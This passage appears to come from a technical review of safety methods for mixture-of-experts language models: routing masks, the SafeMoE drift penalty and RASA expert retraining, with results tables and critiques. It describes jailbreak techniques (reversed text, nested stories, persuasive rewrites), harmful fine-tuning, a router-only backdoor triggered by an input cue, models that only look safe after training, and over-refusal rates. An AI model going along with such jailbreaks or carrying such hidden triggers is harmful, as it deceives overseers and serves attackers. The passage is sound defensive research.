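$$\mathcal{L} = \text{BCE}(\hat{y}, y^*) + \lambda \sum_{l,e} |B_{l,e}|$$

The first term is binary cross-entropy, which is small when the LSTM's prediction $\hat{y}$ for the adjusted logits matches the desired label $y^*$. The second term pushes entries towards zero unless they earn their keep. After setting all entries of 0.1 or less in size to zero, the team adds what remains to the language model's logits:

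$$s'_{l,e} = s_{l,e} + \alpha\, \sigma_l\, B_{l,e}$$

Here $\sigma_l$ is the standard deviation of the logits in that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. With $\sigma_l = 0.5$, $B_{l,e} = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 1$, the expert's logit rises by 0.2, as in the small-bias example. The mask applies only to the prompt, and the ordinary router handles the answer. In early trials, extending the mask to the answer did not improve the results and let through a larger number of harmful requests of other kinds. This fits SafeStart's finding that much of what determines refusal happens before the answer begins or just after.

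For the main test, te Lintelo and colleagues used a separate benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks. A model withstands a conversation if every answer is coherent and Llama-Guard-3-8B marks none as unsafe. They also ran SteerMoE on this test, using pairs they built from the 537 conversations. The last two columns show, in percentage points, the MASCing mask's effect on harmless requests and on average accuracy across three benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following.

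| Model | Withstood, no steering | With SteerMoE | With MASCing | Refusal of harmless requests | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 52.8% | 59.6% | 84.8% | +2.6 | −4.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 62.0% | 61.2% | 88.0% | +3.2 | −3.1 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 48.8% | 51.2% | 80.4% | +2.9 | −2.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47.6% | 66.8% | 77.2% | +4.1 | −5.3 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.6% | 59.2% | 80.8% | +2.3 | −5.2 |
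| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 51.6% | 58.0% | 87.2% | +3.8 | −3.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.2% | 52.8% | 89.2% | +4.3 | −3.6 |
| Average | 52.5% | 58.4% | 83.9% | +3.3 | −3.8 |

The average gain of 31 points is far larger than any gain SteerMoE achieved, and it is consistent across models. DeepSeekMoE, Hunyuan and Qwen1.5 gained about as much as the others, even though they have shared experts that the mask can't affect.

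The LSTM could have learned to tell single requests from long conversations in its training data without learning anything about refusal. A control experiment makes this much less likely. When the team kept the mask's values but moved them to random experts, Qwen3-30B-A3B withstood 41.1 percent of conversations and Phi-3.5-MoE 51.6 percent. Both results were worse than with no steering, so it matters which experts the mask favours.

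Order seems to matter too. When the team shuffled the tokens before training the LSTM, the resulting mask got Qwen3 to only 57.7 percent.

te Lintelo and colleagues made masks for other purposes as well. One, for services that permit adult fiction, made four models write it more readily, raising the average success rate from 52.6 to 82.0 percent. Another made four models keep out of politics, and the share of political questions on which they took no side rose from 31.8 to 75.4 percent. The cost in accuracy was nearly the same as for the defence.

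### Is a bias better than forcing?

te Lintelo and colleagues think so. When they replaced their bias with forced selection, the average share of conversations withstood fell from 83.9 to 69.0 percent. They suggest that forcing destroys the proportions in which the router mixes its experts.

The result counts against the crudest kind of forcing, but it is weak evidence about SteerMoE's rule. The forced version sets the chosen logits to infinity, which gives those experts the entire output and the other selected experts nothing. In the four-expert layer, expert 3 would contribute 100 percent instead of 50. To avoid this, SteerMoE adds only a tiny margin to the highest score. The team also retrained the LSTM on lists of selected experts instead of logits, so two things changed at once.

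The bias has its own practical weakness, because it works only if $\alpha$ is set correctly. With the mask for political neutrality, Qwen3-30B-A3B behaved as if unsteered up to a strength of 0.75, because the shifts were too small to close the gaps between experts. At 1.25, it took no side on 90.8 percent of political questions. At 1.5, it also declined 50 percentage points more of the harmless questions unrelated to politics. The jailbreak defence worked best on the same model at 1.75 and collapsed at 2, where the model withstood the attack in only 23.1 percent of conversations. On Phi-3.5-MoE, it had already collapsed at 1.5. An operator who raised the strength slightly as a precaution could easily make the model less safe, and a setting that works on one model may fail on another.

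### Steering every request, or only suspicious ones

Both methods adjust every request, so they also worsen responses for harmless users. MASCing increased refusals by 3.3 points and reduced accuracy by 3.8 points. The increase in refusals is small partly because the team tuned each mask to keep it and other side effects within 5 points. Mixtral and Phi-3.5-MoE lost the most accuracy, probably because they run only two experts per token, so swapping one replaces half of the routed computation, compared with an eighth in Qwen3. An operator can trade safety against these side effects by changing the strength of the adjustment. UpSafe°C, a method that adds dedicated safety experts, offers a similar setting called a safety temperature.

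An alternative is to intervene only when a request looks harmful. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Reading, Not Manipulating*, using Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL, mixture-of-experts models that accept images as well as text. An always-on bias towards experts associated with refusal had almost no effect on their main benchmark. At the stronger of two settings, the average attack success rate fell from 41.3 to 39.4 percent on Qwen3-VL and stayed at 84.0 percent on Kimi-VL. The bias worked better on two other benchmarks with Qwen3-VL, cutting the rate from 57.0 to 42.5 percent on one and from 23.0 to 16.0 percent on the other.

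Their detector does not change the routing. It is a simple linear classifier that takes the router logits at the last token of the prompt and returns a fixed refusal if it estimates at least a 40 percent chance that the request is unsafe. It reduced the average attack success rate on the main benchmark to about 4 percent on both models. Router logits can evidently contain plenty of information about harm without being a good place to intervene. Similarly, te Lintelo and colleagues found that a linear classifier predicted Qwen3's behaviour from its logits with 84.7 percent accuracy, but a mask derived from it improved the defence by barely a point.

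The detector's mistakes carry over to anything it triggers. It missed about 14 percent of requests that paired a harmless question with a harmful image. It also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 3 to 5.5 percent on Qwen3-VL and to 12 percent on Kimi-VL. At these rates, if 10 of every 1,000 requests to Kimi-VL were harmful, the detector would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 119 harmless ones. Kimi-VL's accuracy on a general exam benchmark fell from 43 to 37 percent, presumably because the detector rejected some questions.

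A detector could trigger a steering mask instead of a fixed refusal. False alarms would then do less damage, since a steered model still answers most harmless questions, but the model would also answer some of the harmful requests that the detector flagged.

### Steering cannot teach refusal

If expert 3 never learned to refuse, adding 0.2 to its logit only changes which expert answers the request. Te Lintelo and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the model can already produce safe answers, and that routing alone can't supply that ability if the experts lack it. They couldn't make the adult-fiction mask for DeepSeekMoE, Mixtral or Qwen1.5 because a mask requires examples of both behaviours from the same model, and these models never refused such requests. The same problem would arise for a defence if a model never refused a particular kind of harmful request, and the developer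 would then have to train the experts.

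## Can training keep harmful requests on their original route?

A safety-trained model already has experts that can refuse and routers that usually send harmful requests to them. Fine-tuning for some other purpose can upset this arrangement, even if nobody intends it to. Kim and colleagues, at the South Korean university KAIST, designed a method called SafeMoE that penalises such changes while the fine-tuning is under way. Unlike steering, it needs no extra software once training ends. (Liang and colleagues mention a different 2026 method with the same name, which builds dedicated safety experts.)

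### Measuring routing drift

The penalty acts on routing drift, the change in routing weights for the same input after fine-tuning. Let $w_0$ be the parameters of the safety-trained model, $w$ those of the fine-tuned model, and $p_i(x \mid w)$ the routing weight of expert $i$ in one layer for a harmful instruction $x$. Kim and colleagues define drift as the KL divergence between the two sets of weights:

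$$d(w, x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(x \mid w_0)\, \ln \frac{p_i(x \mid w_0)}{p_i(x \mid w)}$$

Each term is multiplied by the original weight, so the experts that had the largest weights in the original model count most. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a layer has three experts, and fine-tuning moves the weights for a harmful request from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). The drift is

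$$0.6 \ln \frac{0.6}{0.3} + 0.3 \ln \frac{0.3}{0.3} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.4} = 0.416 + 0 - 0.139 \approx 0.28 \text{ nats}$$

Now suppose the weights move from (0.36, 0.34, 0.30) to (0.34, 0.36, 0.30). The drift is

$$0.36 \ln \frac{0.36}{0.34} + 0.34 \ln \frac{0.34}{0.36} + 0.30 \ln \frac{0.30}{0.30} \approx 0.001 \text{ nats}$$

In a model that selects one routed expert per token, such as Llama 4 Scout, both changes send the request to a different expert, although the second drift is more than 200 times smaller. A large drift can also leave the selection unchanged. Moving from (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) gives a drift of 0.37 nats, the largest of the three, but expert 1 still runs. So a penalty that keeps drift small does not guarantee that the router selects the same experts.

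In Kim and colleagues' plots, the drift on harmful requests stays below about 0.003 nats, even for models that end up answering most of those requests unsafely. A drift that small could come from slight changes everywhere or from larger changes in a few layers or on a few requests, so it doesn't show how many selections changed.

### Drift and harmfulness rise together

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned three models in two ways to test whether drift correlates with a loss of safety. The benign run used 5,500 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset. The harmful run used 5,000 examples from SAMSum, a dataset of summarized dialogues, mixed with 500 harmful examples from BeaverTails. At intervals during training, they measured drift on harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and the share of those requests that got an unsafe answer. The table shows the correlation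 between the two measurements.

| Model | Benign fine-tuning | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Unsafe answers also became more common in the benign runs, though less so than in the harmful ones. A customer with no bad intentions can therefore weaken a model's refusals.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each one compares successive snapshots of a single training run, and almost everything about a model moves further from its starting point as fine-tuning goes on. The number of completed training steps would probably also correlate strongly with harmfulness, so a strong correlation doesn't show that a particular change made the model unsafe. The very small p-values don't strengthen the evidence, because they were calculated as if the snapshots were independent observations.

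Drift and harmfulness could also have a common cause. Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that much of the safety loss from fine-tuning comes from poor training settings. By choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of steps, they reduced the share of unsafe answers, which started at 16 percent. A learning rate that is too high changes the parameters more at every step. These larger changes could both shift the routes and weaken refusal, even if the new routes don't themselves weaken refusal.

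An intervention gives better evidence. *SafeMoE*, the slides for a conference talk by Kim, Song and colleagues, describes a test that gave a fine-tuned model the original model's routing weights and left its parameters unchanged. Harmfulness fell, and since only the routing differed, this is a good reason to think that drift is part of the cause.

The test would be more convincing with a control that imposes an unrelated route. Imposing any different route might make the answers less coherent, and the judge might label fewer of them unsafe for that reason alone.

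### The penalty

SafeMoE averages the drift over a set of harmful instructions $D_h$ and over the model's layers $L$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(w) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_h}\, \mathbb{E}_{l \in L}\; D_{\text{KL}}\!\left( \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{s^{(l)}(x \mid w_0)}{\tau}\right) \,\Big\|\, \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{s^{(l)}(x \mid w)}{\tau}\right) \right)$$

Here $s^{(l)}$ stands for the router logits in layer $l$, and $\tau$ is a temperature. Kim and colleagues use 100 harmful instructions and don't need model answers to them, because the penalty applies only to the routing.

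The temperature determines which experts affect the penalty most. Dividing the logits by a number below 1 widens the gaps between them, so softmax gives nearly all the weight to the top-ranked experts. If the original model gives a harmful request logits of 2.0, 1.5, 1.6 and −1.0 in the same four-expert layer as before, experts 1 and 3 run. The table shows the penalty, in nats, for two changes of equal size.

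| Temperature | Expert 3 falls from 1.6 to 1.4 | Expert 4 rises from −1.0 to −0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0040 | 0.0004 |
| 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.020 | practically 0 |

The first change replaces expert 3 with expert 2, while the second leaves the selection unchanged. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 makes the penalty on the harmful change five times larger and removes the penalty on the harmless one. In the team's tests on OLMoE, lower temperatures reduced harmfulness substantially with almost no effect on performance on the task the model was learning. For each experiment, the team picked the lowest temperature between 0.1 and 1.3 that kept the loss in task accuracy within 1 percent.

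The penalty applies only at the last token of each instruction. By then the model has processed the whole request and is about to answer, and SafeStart's results suggest that this is a sensible point to apply the penalty. Nothing directly constrains how the answer's tokens are routed.

### How training alternates

The obvious way to use the penalty is to add it to the ordinary training loss and minimise the sum at every step. That would mean running the harmful instructions through the model every time, which is expensive. Kim and colleagues alternate instead:

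1. Before training, run the 100 harmful instructions through the safety-trained model once and store the router's output for each layer.
2. Fine-tune the model on the customer's data in the usual way.
3. At a fixed interval, run through the harmful instructions in batches. After each batch, update the model to bring its routing closer to the stored values.
4. Return to the customer's data, and repeat until training ends.

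Storing the reference values removes the need to keep the original model in memory. For OLMoE, which has 16 layers of 64 experts, this means storing 102,400 numbers.

The default interval between corrections is one epoch, a full pass through the training data. With 5,500 examples in batches of 32, an epoch takes about 172 steps, and the team trains for three epochs. The model therefore drifts for a whole epoch before each correction. If the harmful instructions also come in batches of 32, each correction takes four updates, or about 12 in total, compared with more than 500 updates on the customer's data.

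SafeMoE therefore adds little training time. Ordinary fine-tuning of OLMoE took 809 seconds on average, and SafeMoE added 17 seconds, or 2.1 percent. SaLoRA, one of the defences used for comparison, nearly doubled the training time.

### Results on mixed data

For the main experiments, the team kept the same mix of legitimate and harmful examples. The legitimate task was either summarising dialogues or writing SQL database queries. The table gives the percentage of JailbreakBench requests that received an answer Llama-Guard-4 classified as unsafe. The last column gives the score on the legitimate task without and with SafeMoE. This score measures word overlap with a reference for summaries and exact matches for SQL.

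| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | No defence | Best of four other defences | SafeMoE | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, summaries | 0 | 62 | 13 | 5 | 49.3 → 48.9 |
| OLMoE, SQL | 0 | 64 | 33 | 17 | 58.5 → 59.0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, summaries | 3 | 49 | 11 | 0 | 50.4 → 50.6 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, SQL | 3 | 37 | 8 | 1 | 70.2 → 69.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, summaries | 0 | 70 | 25 | 1 | 52.0 → 51.0 |
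| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, SQL | 0 | 72 | 21 | 4 | 70.1 → 69.1 |

SafeMoE did better than every other defence in all six cases, and the models still learned their tasks. The penalty and the test used different harmful instructions, so the effect carried over to requests not used in training. It also carried over to a second benchmark, HEx-PHI, where the share of unsafe answers from the OLMoE summarisation model fell from 79.7 to 6.3 percent.

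The abstract's example is OLMoE's fall from 62 to 5. But when the same model was fine-tuned on SQL, it answered 17 percent of harmful requests unsafely despite the protection, up from none before fine-tuning. The protection therefore depends on what the customer trains the model to do, and a provider can't assume that a good result on one task will hold for another.

The comparison with other defences also depends on the rule for tuning them. Kim and colleagues chose the settings that gave the fewest unsafe answers while reducing task accuracy by at most 1 percent. Under that rule, Antidote, which removes parameters linked to harmful answers, had an unsafe-answer rate of 40 percent on OLMoE's summarisation task. A stronger setting would have cut that to 18 percent but lowered the task score by another 0.6 points. SafeMoE's 5 percent is still better, but the gap is much smaller than in the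 main comparison.

### Results on purely harmful data

The team tested five larger models with a more severe attack that used 500 harmful examples and no legitimate data. MMLU-Redux tests knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Unsafe answers before | No defence | SafeMoE | MMLU-Redux before | No defence | SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2% | 84% | 7% | 85.4 | 77.5 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1% | 67% | 4% | 89.6 | 89.1 | 88.8 |
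| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2% | 83% | 2% | 83.3 | 80.7 | 81.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7% | 79% | 3% | 90.4 | 89.5 | 89.8 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 7% | 78% | 8% | 78.9 | 66.5 | 78.4 |

The method evidently works on much larger models and on several router designs. But the attack is easier to defend against than it seems, because the data contain nothing useful to learn. A defence that cancelled the fine-tuning would restore every model's original scores and appear to work perfectly. The experiments on mixed data are more informative because the model has to learn from the useful data while resisting the harmful data.

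SafeMoE seems to have cancelled much of the effect of harmful fine-tuning on Mixtral. The fine-tuning lowered the model's MMLU-Redux score by 12 points, and SafeMoE recovered nearly all of them, even though its penalty was calculated only on harmful instructions. Kim and colleagues attribute the recovery to less overfitting to the harmful data. If they are right, the penalty restrains fine-tuning more generally.

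Llama 4 Scout gave fewer unsafe answers after the attack than before it, as did Qwen1.5-MoE in the earlier experiments. Preserving the original routing exactly wouldn't be expected to reduce unsafe answers. The team found that SafeMoE had raised the routing weights of the top-ranked experts above their original levels.

A low temperature could be one reason. In the four-expert example at a temperature of 0.1, lowering expert 1's logit by 0.2 adds a penalty of 0.096 nats, while raising it by the same amount adds only 0.028. An update that overshoots is therefore penalized less than one that falls short.

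### What the penalty holds in place

In most of these experiments, fine-tuning left the routers and experts unchanged. The team used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's parameters and trains small matrices added to some of them. They added these matrices only to the attention parts of the model, which combine information from different tokens before the experts run. For OLMoE, this meant training about a million parameters, or 0.015 percent of the total.

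The routes drifted anyway, because a router's logits also depend on the hidden state it receives. The penalty can therefore restore the logits only by moving the hidden state back towards its original value, at least in the directions that affect the router. As a result, SafeMoE preserves part of the model's internal representation of a harmful request along with the route. Attention in later layers also uses that representation, so the model might keep refusing even if the route itself contributed little to the refusal.

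Testing a penalty on the hidden states that makes no reference to routing would help separate these explanations, but none of the four other defences uses one. SafeInstr adds examples of safe answers to the data, SaLoRA starts the LoRA matrices from values computed on safe examples, and Antidote and SafeDelta alter the parameters after training. SafeMoE outperforms all four, but this does not show that routing is the reason.

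The team also tried full fine-tuning on OLMoE, which can change all the parameters, including those of the experts. The share of unsafe answers was 58 percent without the penalty and 2 percent with it, and the penalty added 2.3 percent to the training time. Kim and colleagues take this as confirmation that routing is central to safety, because the model still refused after its experts had been exposed to harmful data. The result does show that the method isn't limited to LoRA. But the penalty could now change every parameter that affects the routing, so the hidden states could still explain the refusals instead of the routing itself.

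Drift was much larger in OLMoE's upper layers than in its lower ones, and applying the penalty only to the upper half worked about as well as applying it everywhere. The team attributes this to models' tendency to distinguish harmful content only after the middle layers. Accumulated changes probably contribute too, because LoRA changes the attention in every layer, and a router near the top receives a hidden state that has passed through many altered layers.

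### Whom does the method protect?

*Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) groups defences by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning. SafeMoE acts during fine-tuning, so it protects a model only if whoever runs the training chooses to use it.

That condition holds for a company that offers fine-tuning as a service. The company can apply the penalty to every job without finding the harmful examples in the customer's data, and the customer cannot switch it off. The method also suits someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model for a legitimate purpose and does not want to weaken its refusals by accident.

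An attacker who has downloaded the parameters can leave out the penalty. The results would then be those in the "no defence" columns, where up to 84 percent of answers are unsafe. Only a defence built into the released parameters could still have an effect.

A company that runs its own fine-tuning service still has to worry about other attacks. The tests above used plain harmful requests, and in Liang and colleagues' experiments SafeMoE barely improved resistance to jailbreaks. The penalty also controls only where a request goes, so it doesn't prevent changes to the experts themselves. *RASET* shows that changing a few experts can defeat refusal while the routes stay nearly the same.

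## Why is controlling the route not enough on its own?

SafeMoE keeps a harmful request on the route it took before fine-tuning. This protects against plain harmful requests, because the safety-trained model refused nearly all of them on that route. But it doesn't help against a jailbreak that already worked on the safety-trained model, because it preserves the route on which the model complied.

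A developer can respond to jailbreaks by collecting the successful ones, writing a refusal for each, and fine-tuning the whole model, including its routers, on these examples. In *RASA*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that such training can make a mixture-of-experts model look safe without repairing the experts that produced the harmful answers.

### The alignment shortcut

Suppose a jailbreak produces logits of 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and −1.0 in the four-expert layer, so experts 1 and 2 run and the model complies, but it would refuse if expert 3 ran instead of expert 2. Training can lower the loss by changing expert 2 until the model refuses, or by raising expert 3's logit by 0.2 so that it replaces expert 2. The second change leaves expert 2 as it was and stops it from learning anything more from these prompts, because experts that don't run receive no training signal.

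Liang and colleagues call this an alignment shortcut and expect it to cause two problems. A differently worded jailbreak may push expert 3's logit back down, so that the unrepaired expert 2 runs again. And if training makes the refusing experts dominant, they will also run on harmless requests, and the model will refuse too often. *MESA* (2026) makes the related criticism that conventional safety training degrades performance by adapting all parameters in the same way.

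### Restoring the original routes

To test for the shortcut, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned all of OLMoE's parameters on jailbreaks paired with refusals. When they then restored the original routing, the model's harmlessness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.99–1.00 to 0.54–0.61. Mixtral-8x7B's score fell by about 0.4. After training with RASA, their own method, OLMoE's score fell only to 0.94–0.96.

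So the new routes were responsible for much, but not all, of the apparent safety. Before any training, OLMoE scored 0.47 on FlipAttack, which reverses the text of a request, 0.10 on DeepInception, which hides it inside nested stories, and 0.24 on Persuasion, which rewrites it as a persuasive appeal. If only the routing had changed, restoring it should have brought back those scores. Instead, the scores were 0.54–0.61, so about half of the gain survived on DeepInception, 39 to 49 percent on Persuasion, and 13 to 27 percent on FlipAttack. Ordinary fine-tuning evidently taught the rest of the model something about refusing. Some of that may lie in the attention parameters, which full fine-tuning also changes.

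RASA's good result is partly due to its design, which trains experts on the routes the router already chooses. Restoring the original routes therefore brings the experts close to the conditions they were trained under. Full fine-tuning changes experts and routers together, and the experts may work badly on routes they weren't trained on. Part of the fall to 0.54–0.61 could come from this mismatch.

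The fully fine-tuned models are also a weak baseline. Training on DeepInception left OLMoE unusable. It refused every harmless question in XSTest, a benchmark of questions that only look sensitive, and scored 0.00 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing would score 0.25. A model trained more gently, with harmless requests included, might rely much less on the shortcut.

### How RASA separates repair from routing

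RASA trains the experts and the router at different times. In the experiments, it ran for three rounds of the same four steps.

1. Pair the prompts. Match plain requests from the benchmark AdvBench that the model refuses with jailbreak versions that it answers. Liang and colleagues repeat this check in every round, so fewer pairs qualify as the model improves.
2. Score the experts. Those that run much more often on the jailbreaks than on the refused requests are "safety-critical" in RASA's sense.
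3. Retrain those experts to refuse. The router and all other experts stay frozen.
4. Retrain the router. All experts stay frozen, and the router learns to treat jailbreaks more like the requests that the model refused.

The third step uses the ordinary language-modelling loss on a refusal $y$ to a jailbreak $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{expert}} = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Another language model writes the refusals in varied wording so that the experts don't just memorise one stock phrase. Because the router is frozen, training can't lower this loss by raising expert 3's logit directly and has to change the selected experts instead. Training can still affect routing indirectly, because a retrained expert changes the hidden state that later layers receive, which can shift their routes.

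The fourth step averages the routing weights over all refused requests in a batch and over all jailbreaks in it. The loss is the KL divergence between the two averages, itself averaged over the $L$ layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{router}} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} D_{\text{KL}}\!\left( \bar{p}^{(l)}_{\text{refused}} \,\Big\|\, \bar{p}^{(l)}_{\text{jailbreak}} \right)$$

SafeMoE's penalty has a similar form, but its reference is the same request in the original model.

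The method takes fairly little computing time. On OLMoE, finding the experts took about 20 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, and each round of training took about 4 minutes on four such processors. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, finding the experts took about 1.5 hours and each round took about 9 minutes. In most settings, using a quarter to a half of the available jailbreak samples worked about as well as using all of them.

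### Training the router alone does not work

Liang and colleagues also ran each phase without the other. The table shows harmlessness on the jailbreak used in training.

| Model and jailbreak | Original | Router only | Experts only | Both phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, FlipAttack | 0.47 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMoE, DeepInception | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| OLMoE, Persuasion | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
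| Qwen3, FlipAttack | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3, DeepInception | 0.04 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3, Persuasion | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Training the router alone never noticeably improved safety, and on OLMoE it made the model less safe against all three jailbreaks. Pushing jailbreaks towards the average route of refused requests didn't make the model refuse them. The same experts still receive a different hidden state when the request is a jailbreak, and they may never have learned to refuse when given that state.

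Part of the problem may be that the loss compares only averages. Suppose a layer has two experts, and every refused request has routing weights of (0.5, 0.5). One jailbreak has weights of (0.9, 0.1) and another has (0.1, 0.9). The jailbreaks also average (0.5, 0.5), so the loss is zero even though neither follows the route of a refused request. The loss also doesn't depend on the model's answer, so it gives the router no signal about which changes lead to a refusal.

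Routing can do more when the training signal concerns behaviour. *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* describes an experiment that froze OLMoE's experts and fine-tuned only the router to produce a target behaviour whenever the input contained a trigger. The behaviour then appeared on about 99.8 percent of triggered inputs, and accuracy on ordinary inputs held up. The masks that te Lintelo and colleagues trained also change only routing, and they raised resistance to multi-turn jailbreaks by 31 points. These results are compatible with RASA's if the router can bring out behaviour the experts are already capable of but can't create behaviour they lack. RASA's ablation therefore rules out only one way of training the router.

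Training the experts alone produced nearly all of the improvement. Adding the router phase raised the average score on the training jailbreak from 0.94 to 1.00 and lowered over-refusal from 0.18 to 0.14. On jailbreaks left out of training, however, the average score was lower with both phases (0.24) than with experts only (0.30), although Liang and colleagues claim that the router phase improves resistance to other jailbreaks. About half of the gap comes from Qwen3 trained on FlipAttack, which scored 0.90 on DeepInception without router training and 0.50 with it.

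Alternating the phases worked somewhat better than training experts and routers together. Joint training scored 0.06 to 0.08 lower on FlipAttack and DeepInception when trained on those attacks, and it raised over-refusal in all six runs.

### Unseen jailbreaks

Liang and colleagues report that training on one kind of jailbreak often makes the model safer against others. The full results are below, with scores on the training jailbreak in italics.

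| Model and training | FlipAttack | DeepInception | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, original | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| OLMoE, trained on FlipAttack | *1.00* | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| OLMoE, trained on DeepInception | 0.38 | *1.00* | 0.16 |
| OLMoE, trained on Persuasion | 0.39 | 0.58 | *1.00* |
| OLMoE, trained on all three | *1.00* | *1.00* | *0.98* |
| Qwen3, original | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3, trained on FlipAttack | *1.00* | 0.50 | 0.18 |
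| Qwen3, trained on DeepInception | 0.02 | *1.00* | 0.19 |
| Qwen3, trained on Persuasion | 0.00 | 0.06 | *1.00* |
| Qwen3, trained on all three | *1.00* | *1.00* | *1.00* |

Training on one jailbreak does not generally transfer to others in these results. Of the twelve cells where a model was trained on one jailbreak and tested on another, six are better than the original model and six are worse. The only two large gains are both on DeepInception, where OLMoE trained on Persuasion gained 0.48 and Qwen3 trained on FlipAttack gained 0.46, so that jailbreak may be easy to defend against. The other ten changes average about zero.

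Training on all three jailbreaks worked almost perfectly on all three, but the table can't show whether it would help against a fourth. (Against an adaptive attack spread over several turns, RASA reached only 0.20.)

The model could also have achieved perfect scores on the training jailbreaks by learning a much simpler rule than "refuse harmful requests". FlipAttack prompts are easy to recognise by their reversed text. RASA trains the experts to refuse them but includes no harmless requests with reversed text, so a model could learn to refuse anything written backwards. XSTest wouldn't reveal this, because its harmless questions use ordinary wording.

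The choice of judge matters less. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers in the main table. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also judged answers from OLMoE after it was trained on all three jailbreaks. Claude's scores were 0.96, 0.95 and 0.93, slightly lower than GPT-4o-mini's but still high.

### Over-refusal and the random-expert control

Training on a single jailbreak changed OLMoE's over-refusal rate on XSTest from 0.17 to between 0.12 and 0.24, and raised Qwen3's from 0.05 to between 0.09 and 0.16. Training on all three jailbreaks raised Qwen3's rate to 0.24. (The February 2026 version of the paper put the rate at 0.34 for both models.) Liang and colleagues describe over-refusal as controlled, which is fair in comparison with full fine-tuning, but Qwen3 is noticeably worse to use when it refuses about a quarter of these harmless questions.

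General ability didn't suffer. After training on all three jailbreaks, the average score on MMLU, GSM8K (a mathematics benchmark) and TruthfulQA rose from 0.58 to 0.62 in OLMoE and from 0.83 to 0.86 in Qwen3. Mixtral-8x7B stayed within 0.02 of its original scores on MMLU and GSM8K. Its harmlessness rate was at least 0.97, and its over-refusal rate was about 0.19.

One ablation poses a problem for RASA. In it, Liang and colleagues repeated the training with the same number of randomly chosen experts. The next table shows each variant's average over the six single-jailbreak runs (two models with three jailbreaks each).

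| What was trained | Training jailbreak | Other jailbreaks | General ability | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original models) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Router only | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Selected experts only | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| RASA, both phases | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Random experts | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| All parameters | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.78 |

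Fine-tuning random experts or the full model worked as well as fine-tuning selected experts against the jailbreak used in training, and far better against the others. Fully fine-tuned models resisted 92 percent of unseen jailbreaks, while RASA's resisted 24 percent. This is the opposite of what the shortcut argument predicts, because if full fine-tuning left dangerous experts unrepaired, unseen jailbreaks should reach them.

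The last column explains much of this. A model that refuses 78 percent of harmless but sensitive-looking questions will also refuse most jailbreaks, whatever its experts have learned. The same trade-off appears within RASA. When Liang and colleagues doubled both phases of Qwen3's training on Persuasion, its score on DeepInception rose from 0.06 to 0.98, and its over-refusal rose from 0.16 to 0.60.

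Over-refusal doesn't explain everything, though. With random experts trained on FlipAttack alone, OLMoE scored 1.00, 0.96 and 0.84 on the three jailbreaks, with over-refusal of 0.34. Those scores are close to what RASA achieved when trained on all three jailbreaks, for which the February version gives the same over-refusal rate. RASA kept somewhat more general ability, 0.62 compared with 0.57.

Liang and colleagues see the random-expert result as further evidence for the shortcut. They argue that changing arbitrary experts produces refusals by disturbing the routing, so a high score on one jailbreak is no evidence of repair. They are right about the score, and the same applies to RASA's own perfect scores. Their explanation of the refusals still needs the routing-restoration test on the models whose random experts were retrained. If those models' harmlessness fell to around 0.5, the explanation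 would hold. If it stayed above 0.9, retraining random experts would count as repair just as much as retraining selected ones.

### Which experts does RASA repair?

In OLMoE, RASA picks the 128 experts with the highest scores in each batch. Over a whole training run, it picked between 234 and 265 different experts, depending on the jailbreak, and 86 to 96 percent of these were in the first four layers. Those layers contain only 256 experts, so RASA retrained at least 200 of them at some point, and very few experts elsewhere. In this model, that comes close to retraining all the experts in the first four layers. The paper describes the selection as 10 to 15 percent of the experts per layer, but that is an average over layers that were retrained almost completely and layers that weren't retrained at all.

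The early layers dominate this selection because their scores vary more from batch to batch. When Liang and colleagues ranked the experts by average score instead, the top 128 were spread more evenly, with 4 to 12 in each of the 16 layers.

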